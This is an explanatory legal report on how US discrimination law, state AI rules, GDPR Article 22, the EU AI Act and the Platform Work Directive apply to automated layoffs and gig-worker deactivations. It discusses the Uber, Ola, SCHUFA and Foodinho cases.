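Former leaders of the enforcement agencies have replied that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion contradicts decades of Supreme Court decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that the office relied on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignored how the majority resolved the conflict. The office's views guide the executive branch but do not bind judges. In its opinion, the office acknowledges that Congress accepted disparate-impact liability in 1991.

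The four-fifths rule may also lose its official standing. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the plan to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. The law firm NT Lakis notes that OPM has already removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel regulations, although agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. Rescission would not repeal Title VII or prevent a court from hearing evidence about standard deviations.

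Another proposal would reduce the data available about workforces. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to end a requirement, in force since 1966, for companies with at least 100 employees to report their staff by sex, race and job category each year. The proposal also covers the related forms for unions, schools, and state and local governments (EEOC, 2026). A sharp fall in one group between two annual reports could give investigators a reason to investigate, although the reports could not show whether a particular layoff was discriminatory because they do not list layoffs or ages.

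### Private lawsuits

Workers can still sue under Title VII, the ADEA and state laws, whatever the EEOC prioritises. They generally have to file a charge with the agency before bringing a Title VII or ADEA claim, but they do not need its agreement to sue.

Automated scores could make it easier for workers to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action by about 1.5 million women partly because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about pay and promotion. If an employer ranks everyone with the same model, the workers can at least point to one practice that affected them all. Workday tries to avoid that conclusion by arguing that each customer configures its tools differently, but that argument would be weaker for a single employer that used one ranking.

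Arbitration agreements like Meta's can remove this advantage. A worker trying to prove disparate impact in arbitration still needs records on everyone in the pool, and has to pay an expert to analyse them for one person's claim. Statistics that succeed in one hearing may not help the next worker, who might never hear about them. An individual leave claim is easier to bring in arbitration because it depends on one person's score.

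### State rules and New York City's audit law

Several states have clarified that their discrimination laws cover automated decisions. California's regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to computer processes that make decisions about workers or help people make them. An employer therefore cannot avoid the regulations by having a manager approve the list. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. The regulations also extend the definition of an agent to companies that use such a system to perform an employer's traditional functions.

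Butzel reports that the Meta plaintiffs accuse the company of failing to test for bias, which they say California requires. The state's regulations make testing, or its absence, relevant evidence, but do not impose a general duty to test. The quality of the testing, its results and what the employer did about them are also relevant. If a company followed the advice to test through its lawyers and wants to rely on a favourable audit in court, it will probably have to give up the secrecy that protects an unfavourable one.

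Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has explicitly prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in discharge, discipline or tenure, as well as in hiring and promotion. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics.

In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted broader disparate-impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination. They cover employment practices in general, including automated tools, so a worker does not have to show that a product, such as a weighted spreadsheet, counts as AI.

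A law Colorado passed in 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including employment decisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have continued to rework it, so accounts of the 2024 version are a poor guide to an employer's duties. A federal executive order of December 2025 also specifically criticized Colorado's act and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

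A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law probably changes little, because Title VII already makes employers responsible for the practices they use, whoever designed them.

New York City's Local Law 144 does not cover layoffs, though it is often mentioned in discussions of AI layoffs. It requires an independent bias audit of certain automated tools before an employer uses them for an "employment decision", which it defines as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. Carlton Fields cites the law as a reason to test tools used for hiring and firing, and the Meta plaintiffs allege that the company broke it. An employer that used the same score for promotions and layoffs might need an audit because of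 the promotions. That audit would compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal a penalty for age, disability or leave.

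## European data protection and AI law on automated dismissal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, restricts serious decisions that software makes alone, even if they are accurate and unbiased. A worker can therefore challenge an automated dismissal without showing that it hurt women, older people or any other group. The GDPR protects anyone whose personal data an organisation uses, so self-employed drivers can rely on it as well as employees.

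### The three parts of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A worker who relies on it must show that there was a decision, that software made it without meaningful human involvement, and that the effects were serious enough. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the worker never objects.

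The effects of losing work are rarely disputed. Ending a contract has legal effects, and closing a driver's account stops the driver's income from that platform. Smaller decisions are harder to classify. The Dutch law firm De Clercq describes a 2021 ruling in which Amsterdam's district court found that one of Uber's automated processes did not affect drivers enough to meet the legal threshold.

Most arguments are about the word "solely", because companies can usually point to an employee who was involved at some stage. The European regulators' guidance, as summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), requires that the involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the result. A manager who signs 100 dismissal letters without opening a file would not meet that standard.

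Automated processing includes simple software, such as a spreadsheet that adds up points and triggers dismissal letters, as well as trained models.

### Exceptions and access to the data

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Dismissals fit these exceptions poorly. Employers have long dismissed people without automation, so they would struggle to show that it is necessary. A platform with hundreds of thousands of drivers has a better argument that it needs automation to briefly block an account while it investigates fraud. Consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health, trade union membership or biometric data.

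A company that relies on the exception for contracts or consent must at least let the worker ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A decision made by software is still automated if a person later reverses it on appeal. If software suspends a driver on Monday and an employee lifts the suspension on Friday, the driver has lost four days' work through an automated decision, and that decision was lawful only if one of the exceptions applied.

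Workers can also request a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, whether or not software made the decision. The company normally has a month to reply. A laid-off employee can use this right to ask for their selection score and appraisals, which few private employees in the United States can do before a lawsuit. However, colleagues' scores are their own personal data, so the worker normally cannot check the whole ranking, which a US federal employee can do.

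If the decision falls under Article 22, the company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Companies often resist explaining the logic because they regard the workings of their software as a trade secret.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its Indian rival Ola. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported the drivers, most of whom were British. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies ran their European businesses from the Netherlands.

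One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Uber sent each of them a message calling the decision final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, only one of the four messages described what the driver was accused of doing. Nobody at Uber spoke to the drivers or heard their side.

Uber said that software only flagged possible fraud and that people made the decisions. A specialised risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated each flag using internal protocols and its own experience. Two of its employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

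The district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and ruled against the drivers. EU Law Analysis (2021) points out that Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's. The first ruling therefore did little to endorse the Kraków team's work.

The appeal court treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions because Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. The court found no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

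The court did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, and Uber's investigators may have been more careful than the evidence showed. But only Uber had the records, so it was reasonable to expect Uber to produce them. The requirement for two people to agree is also weak evidence of a careful review, because both could have relied on the same faulty flag.

### What the drivers won

The other two cases were mostly about how the companies managed drivers who were still working. In the second Uber case, drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their average ratings. In the Ola case, drivers asked about ride allocation, an "earning profile" and a fraud probability score. The district court had found in 2021 that Ola made solely automated decisions to deduct money from drivers' pay. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights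 Blog (2021) that this was the first such finding for workers that he knew of.

The appeal court applied Article 22 much more broadly than the district court had. It held that the article covered ride assignment, fare calculation, driver ratings and Ola's fraud score, as well as Uber's deactivations for suspected fraud. A fraud score could therefore count as a decision even before a driver lost their account.

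The court ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind its decisions, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. As Metikoš explains, Uber and Ola also had to disclose the factors in their automated decisions and the weight of each factor at an aggregate level. The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court replied that they could protect those secrets without withholding everything.

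The drivers lost on some points. The court refused one driver's request in the second Uber case. It also held that the right to an explanation of the logic applies only to solely automated decisions. If an employee had deactivated a driver after a real review, the driver could still request personal data, but not an explanation of how the software had flagged them.

Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He also argues that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority adopted in a 2020 case. The objection matters for layoffs because a manager nearly always signs the final list. If the manager's review is just meaningful enough to avoid Article 22, the employee loses the right to learn how the score worked, even if the score largely determined the result.

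The order entitled the drivers to information, not reinstatement. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with it for two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, and imposed €584,000 in penalties. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a further €4,000 would accrue for each day of delay. The court ruled against a third driver because it considered Uber's explanation sufficient. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

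### An €825 million fine

A separate complaint led to a much larger fine. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes this as the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

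The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. Software had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently deactivated some of them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. This finding is stronger than the appeal court's 2023 finding that Uber had failed to prove its reviewers did anything meaningful.

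Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The figure supports its argument that the fine is disproportionate, but it doesn't include temporary suspensions, or deactivations for other reasons or in other years. Uber has appealed. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final court decision and that Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to.

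The drivers will not receive the fine. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Another collective claim in the Dutch courts relies on Article 22 to challenge Uber's automated pay and ride allocation, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

### SCHUFA

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a decision divided between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

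The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans to people with low scores in almost every case. The Court of Justice was concerned that borrowers would otherwise have no effective protection, because the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies without individuals having to invoke it.

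The case was about loans, but the court's reference to ending a contract makes the ruling easy to apply to employment. Suppose a software vendor's model ranks 1,000 employees and recommends the lowest 100 for layoff. Managers can change the list but replace only two names. The employer draws strongly on the ranking, so the ranking would probably count as the decision even though a manager signed every layoff letter.

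The court did not say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it, and the rate of agreement alone can mislead. Given a list of 100 workers to lay off, managers who kept 98 names might have read every file and found good reasons for each of those layoffs, while others who replaced 20 names to protect their friends might never have looked at the remaining 80. To tell these cases apart, a court would need to know which records the managers saw, how long they spent on each person, and whether they had to give reasons only when they departed from the list.

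*SCHUFA* applies less clearly if the employer calculates the ranking itself, because no other company shares responsibility for the score. A court could instead decide whether the managers' review was meaningful, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's risk team. If managers almost never examine or change the list, the employer would probably lose under either approach. No court appears to have applied *SCHUFA* to a layoff ranking yet.

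An employer that lost this argument would need one of the three exceptions and probably would not qualify for any. Its safest course is to arrange a real human review before it sends the notices, though experiments on how people review automated recommendations suggest that this is difficult.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The second major ruling concerned what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she might not be able to pay. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and it gave her some information but withheld the rest as a trade secret.

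On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that a company that makes an automated decision about a person must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different.

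That kind of explanation would be useful after a dismissal. A platform could tell a courier that two fewer late deliveries would have kept the account open, and the courier could then check whether those deliveries were late. In a layoff ranking, the employer could tell a worker how many more points would have put them above the cut line. For someone who had been on parental leave, the most revealing figure would be the score they would have received with a full year of output.

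Under the ruling, a company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, but it must then give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This prevents the company from deciding alone what to withhold, though a worker may still need a lawyer to use the procedure, and it may take a long time.

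### The Italian decisions against Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. The first fine, on 10 June 2021, was €2.6 million. Foodinho had about 19,000 riders at the time. Its software gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Riders with higher scores could book delivery slots first, so those with low scores could lose work even if their accounts stayed open.

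The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly told riders how the system worked or ensured that its results were accurate. Riders also had no procedure for obtaining human intervention or contesting decisions, including decisions to exclude them from work. The authority ordered the company to correct these faults and check its algorithms for errors and discrimination. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in 2023.

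The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. After his death, Foodinho sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking his contract. On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

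The Garante found that Foodinho still gave riders no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. The company had also tracked riders' locations when they were not working, passed their data to other companies without telling the riders, and used facial recognition without a sufficient legal basis. The Garante banned further use of the facial recognition data and ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account. Many of the faults were the same as in 2021, so the first fine evidently did little to deter the company.

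### The AI Act's rules for employers

The GDPR mainly lets people challenge the use of their data, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI products and how organisations use them, much as product safety law does. It classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it for decisions on ending work contracts, or for monitoring and evaluating workers. Systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks are exempt from this category unless they profile people, so software that ranks employees by predicted performance would be high-risk even if it only made suggestions.

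| Duty under the AI Act | Who must meet it | What it would involve for a layoff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Maker | Finding and reducing likely harms, such as scores that fall during parental leave |
| Data quality | Maker | Checking training data, such as old appraisals, for errors and bias |
| Documentation and accuracy | Maker | Recording how the tool works, stating its accuracy and building in logs |
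| Design for human oversight | Maker | Letting a person understand, override and stop it |
| Assessment and registration | Maker | Checking that the tool complies before sale and entering it in an EU database |
| Human oversight in use | Employer | Assigning people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Input data | Employer | Using relevant and representative data, where the employer controls them |
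| Monitoring and logs | Employer | Watching for problems and normally keeping logs for at least six months |
| Notice | Employer | Telling workers and their representatives before using it at work, and telling people when it helps to decide about them |
| Explanation | Employer | Explaining the tool's role and the main elements of the decision to a worker who asks |

These duties could address some problems with commercial selection scores, because a vendor would have to state how accurate its tool is. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for a layoff score, and vendors of employment tools assess their own compliance. An employer could therefore lawfully use a mediocre score if the vendor had described it honestly and managed the risks.

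The right to an explanation would fill much of the gap that Metikoš identified. It covers serious decisions that an employer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a manager makes the final choice. It applies only if the worker believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation need not reveal every weight in the model.

The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a layoff spreadsheet that gives two points for each year of service. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to that spreadsheet if nobody reviewed the result.

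A general chatbot is a harder case, because its maker probably did not intend it for dismissals. An organisation that gives such a system a high-risk purpose can take on the maker's duties. An employer that officially adopted ChatGPT to choose people for layoffs might therefore have to document and assess the system as its maker would. It is much less clear how the Act would treat a manager who pasted appraisals into a private account without telling the company.

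### Postponed to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, is now 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, an employer in the EU therefore has no duty under these rules to train the people who oversee a layoff tool or to tell workers about it, although the GDPR and national labour law may require something similar.

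Workers probably cannot use the right to an explanation before December 2027. The right is in a different part of the Act from the duties that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists as postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design, so a company could keep using an old layoff tool for years without meeting most of the new duties.

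The AI Omnibus did not change Article 22. A second proposal, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission's original version, from November 2025, would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have removed the best argument against using the contract exception to justify automated dismissal. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal would make automated decisions easier.

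AK Europa also criticised a plan to limit the right of access to requests made for data protection purposes. At present, a dismissed worker can request their data without giving a reason and use it in an employment case. The limit could give employers grounds to refuse such requests, which might hurt laid-off workers more than the change to Article 22.

The proposal has met resistance. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states removed the change to Article 22 from an early compromise text. A June draft from the European Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member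 states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and would next negotiate with Parliament. Until the two sides agree on a law, Article 22 applies as before.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most solely automated decisions if people can learn of them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

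## The EU Platform Work Directive

Under the GDPR, a platform can let software suspend a worker if the decision fits one of three exceptions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, removes that option by requiring a human to make every decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must also explain the decision and respond quickly if the worker challenges it. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but most missed the deadline.

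### Employees and the self-employed

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Directive covers people who work through a "digital labour platform", a company that provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Uber and Glovo clearly meet this definition, but sites that mainly rent out homes and ordinary companies that rank their own office staff for layoffs do not.

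The EU passed the Directive under two legal powers. Its power over working conditions covers only employees, while its power over data protection covers anyone whose personal data a company uses. Most of the rules on algorithms (Articles 7 to 11) are based on the data protection power, so they also cover self-employed couriers and drivers. According to the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, automated systems affect a self-employed person's earnings much as they affect an employee's. The rules on health and safety and on consulting workers' representatives cover employees only.

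Employment status also affects which laws a worker can use after a deactivation. The Directive leaves national dismissal law unchanged, so an employee can use both, but a self-employed courier can usually use only the Directive. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed. Under Article 5, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

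### What the platform may collect and must disclose

Suppose Ana, a self-employed courier, delivers meals in a country that has put the Directive into law. Under Article 9, the platform must give her a short written description of the automated systems that affect her by her first working day. The description must include the main factors in the systems' decisions, the relative importance of each, and the grounds for suspending or closing her account. Ana can request a detailed version at any time.

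The platform must also warn Ana before it changes a system in a way that affects her working conditions. For example, it should tell her before it lowers the limit for late deliveries from 10% to 5%. Amazon Flex drivers in Texas had to guess how the company calculated their standing, and they would have learned a good deal from such a document. However, the platform only has to disclose the main factors, so Ana probably could not recalculate her own score.

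Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data when workers are neither working nor offering to work, or predict whether they will join a union or a strike. The systems also may not infer workers' health, disability or ethnic origin. Workers' consent does not lift these bans because, according to the recitals, platform workers cannot refuse freely.

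The bans apply less clearly to proxies. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A system that only counts missed shifts doesn't infer illness or predict strikes, so it might comply with Article 7 and still penalise riders for both. A rider would then have to rely on discrimination law.

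The Directive also permits some selfie checks. A platform may not identify Ana by searching a database of many people's faces, but it may compare her selfie with her own earlier photograph if data protection law allows it. Pa Edrissa Manjang lost his Uber Eats account after failing a selfie comparison of this kind.

### "Taken by a human being"

Suppose the software calculates that Ana delivered 12% of her orders late and recommends closing her account. Article 10(5) requires that the decision "be taken by a human being". The rule also covers temporary suspensions and any other decision that would harm her as much. A platform that wants to suspend suspicious accounts at night therefore needs someone on duty to make the decision.

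The Directive is much less specific about what the person deciding on Ana's account must do. Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job and to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing this work. Article 10(5) does not repeat these conditions for the person deciding on Ana's account. It also sets no minimum review time, lists no evidence to check, and does not give Ana a hearing before the decision.

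An employee who receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If the employee approves them all, the platform could argue that a human made all 240 decisions.

A court might well reject that argument, since the rule would protect hardly anyone if a click could satisfy it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to count purely symbolic review as human involvement under the GDPR. But a platform could claim that this ruling does not apply, because the GDPR test is whether a decision was "solely" automated, whereas the test in Article 10(5) is who took it. Governments could settle the matter by requiring the person who decides to have the same competence and authority as the staff who oversee the system, since the Directive allows them to give workers more than its minimum protection.

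Platforms must also evaluate the effects of individual automated or software-supported decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. This can reveal problems that nobody would notice in a single case, such as face-matching software that rejects one group of workers more often than another. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, and may have to stop using the system. The weakness is that the platform evaluates itself, although workers and public authorities can ask for the findings.

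### Reasons, review and correction

When a platform closes a worker's account, Article 11 requires it to give the worker written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can also request an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence and authority for the role. These rights apply even if a person made the decision and software only supported it, which closes the gap Metikoš criticised in the GDPR.

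If Ana asks for a review on 10 March, the platform must send her a precise written reply, with reasons, by 24 March. If closing her account infringed her rights, the platform must correct the decision within two weeks of taking it, by 15 March. The deadline for correcting the decision is therefore nine days before the deadline for replying to her. The two deadlines coincide only if she asks for a review on the day she loses her account.

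If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. Reopening Ana's account does not replace the income she lost while it was closed, but Article 18 gives her a separate right to redress for damage caused by any breach of the Directive.

The platform has to correct a decision only if the decision infringed the worker's rights, and a harsh decision based on accurate records might not infringe them. If the records were wrong, she could argue that the platform broke its duty under the GDPR to keep accurate data. Article 11 does not require a different person to carry out the review, so the employee who approved the deactivation in two minutes may also write the reply.

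A more serious limitation is that Article 11 excludes "business users". A 2019 EU regulation defines them, roughly, as people or companies that offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary, which could include some self-employed drivers. That regulation entitles business users to a statement of reasons and, in most cases, 30 days' notice of termination, but not to a reply within two weeks. The number of drivers affected is uncertain, partly because the regulation covers only online services and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that one of Uber's services was transport. Business users would still have the right to a human decision, because that right comes from Article 10.

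If Ana goes to court, the judge can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. She could then avoid the lack of evidence that hindered the Meta plaintiffs. If Ana presents facts suggesting that the platform removed her for using her rights under the Directive, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

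### Consulting workers' representatives

If Ana were an employee, Article 13 would require the platform to inform and consult her representatives before it introduced an automated system or substantially changed one. The representatives may bring in an expert if they need one to understand the system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert. They cannot veto the system, but they could ask how it treats sick leave before anyone loses work because of it.

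Where national law provides for representatives of self-employed workers, they can receive information about the systems and request reviews, but Article 13 gives them no right to be consulted. The lack of that right gives a platform another reason to resist classifying its couriers as employees.

The Directive adds to data protection law on most of the points that matter in a deactivation:

| Issue | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
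|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Allowed under three exceptions | A person must decide |
| Explanation when software only supported the decision | No right to the software's logic, on the Amsterdam court's reading | Right to an explanation |
| Written reasons | No general duty to send them unasked | Due by the day the decision takes effect |
| Time to answer a challenge | Normally one month | Two weeks |
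| Data collected outside working time | Needs a legal basis | Banned |
| Consultation on new systems | No general right for unions | Required for employees' representatives |

### After the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive. Lithuania's amendments do not change anything for workers until January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

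Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, and that France's labour minister had said France would be late. Finland's government sent its bill to parliament on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). Kowalik notes in *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (2026) that a Polish draft had also appeared by early November.

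Germany's delay is less surprising given that its split coalition made it the only country to abstain when governments adopted the Directive in October 2024 (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has since urged the federal government to present a bill.

A courier in a country that is late in implementing the Directive generally cannot enforce it against a platform. A directive imposes no duties on private companies until the state passes a law to implement it, although judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can. The GDPR still applies in the meantime.

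On deadline day, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urged states to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) mentions no legal action against the late states. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to start proceedings promptly, and point out that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a whistleblower directive. That fine came more than three years after the directive's December 2021 deadline, so the threat of one may do little to speed states up.

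### How national laws treat a deactivation

National laws already differ on whether closing an account counts as dismissing an employee. Since 2021, Spain has presumed that delivery riders are employees, so a platform that removes a rider needs a lawful ground for dismissal or must pay compensation. In France, ride-hailing platforms and drivers' organisations signed an agreement in 2023 on the conditions for suspending and terminating drivers, who remain self-employed.

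Estonia's new law applies to platform work in general. It requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). But an Estonian courier who wants protection under dismissal law must first establish that they are an employee. In ERR News' *Bolt*, ministry adviser Johann Vootele Mäevere said that workers would have to want employment contracts and that each case would depend on courts and labour dispute committees.

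A Spanish rider therefore starts with more protection than an Estonian one, even though Spain missed the deadline and Estonia met it. But Spain's presumption covers only delivery work, so a cleaner or translator there may still have to prove their employment status.

### Objections from platforms and unions

Platforms object most to the presumption of employment. In ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, Mindaugas Liutvinskas, who heads public policy in the Baltics for the delivery company Wolt, argued that the wording seemed to presume an employment contract whenever platform work is paid. Under the Directive, however, the presumption requires facts indicating direction and control, and the platform can rebut it. According to the recitals, it should not automatically reclassify anyone.

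Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, expected the law to change little for it, and the Estonian ministry agreed that the law should not significantly affect either company's business model. This undercuts fears that the presumption will end platform work in its current form, but it also supports the unions' complaint that governments are doing too little. Baltic News' *Bolt* notes that the ministry aimed for the minimum the Directive requires.

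In July, two Finnish union confederations, SAK and STTK, similarly complained that Finland's draft gave workers too little protection and did not achieve the Directive's purpose of stopping companies from disguising employment as self-employment. Demokraatti's *Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa parantava laki lausunnoille* (2026) reports that the presumption in the draft would apply only when authorities handled a case and would not bind platforms directly. A courier would therefore remain self-employed until an official or a judge decided otherwise.

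Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law while adopting the Directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Article 26 forbids governments from using the Directive as a reason to lower the protection platform workers already have. A union would still have to show that the Directive was the reason for a particular cut in protection.

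The Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions, but an employee can suspend an account within minutes and without advance notice, as long as the worker receives written reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. Platforms object that someone who has stolen a courier's login can do a lot of damage while the case waits for an employee. Avoiding that wait mainly means paying for night staff, which a large platform can afford more easily than a small one.

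Platforms could avoid many of these rules by subcontracting. In German food delivery, a courier may work for a small subcontractor that supplies riders to the platform. If the platform blocks the courier, the subcontractor can blame the platform for the lost work, and the platform can reply that it never employed the courier. Article 3 requires member states to give such workers the same protection as those who contract directly with a platform, but lets each state decide how, including by making both companies liable where appropriate. The Bundesrat has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, a proposal that *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports.

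### A law for all workplaces

The Directive does not apply to an ordinary warehouse or office, even if the employer uses the same kind of software as a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workplaces. Parliament wanted employers to inform and consult workers about such systems, and humans to make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes in pay. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but the Commission must give reasons if it refuses such a request.

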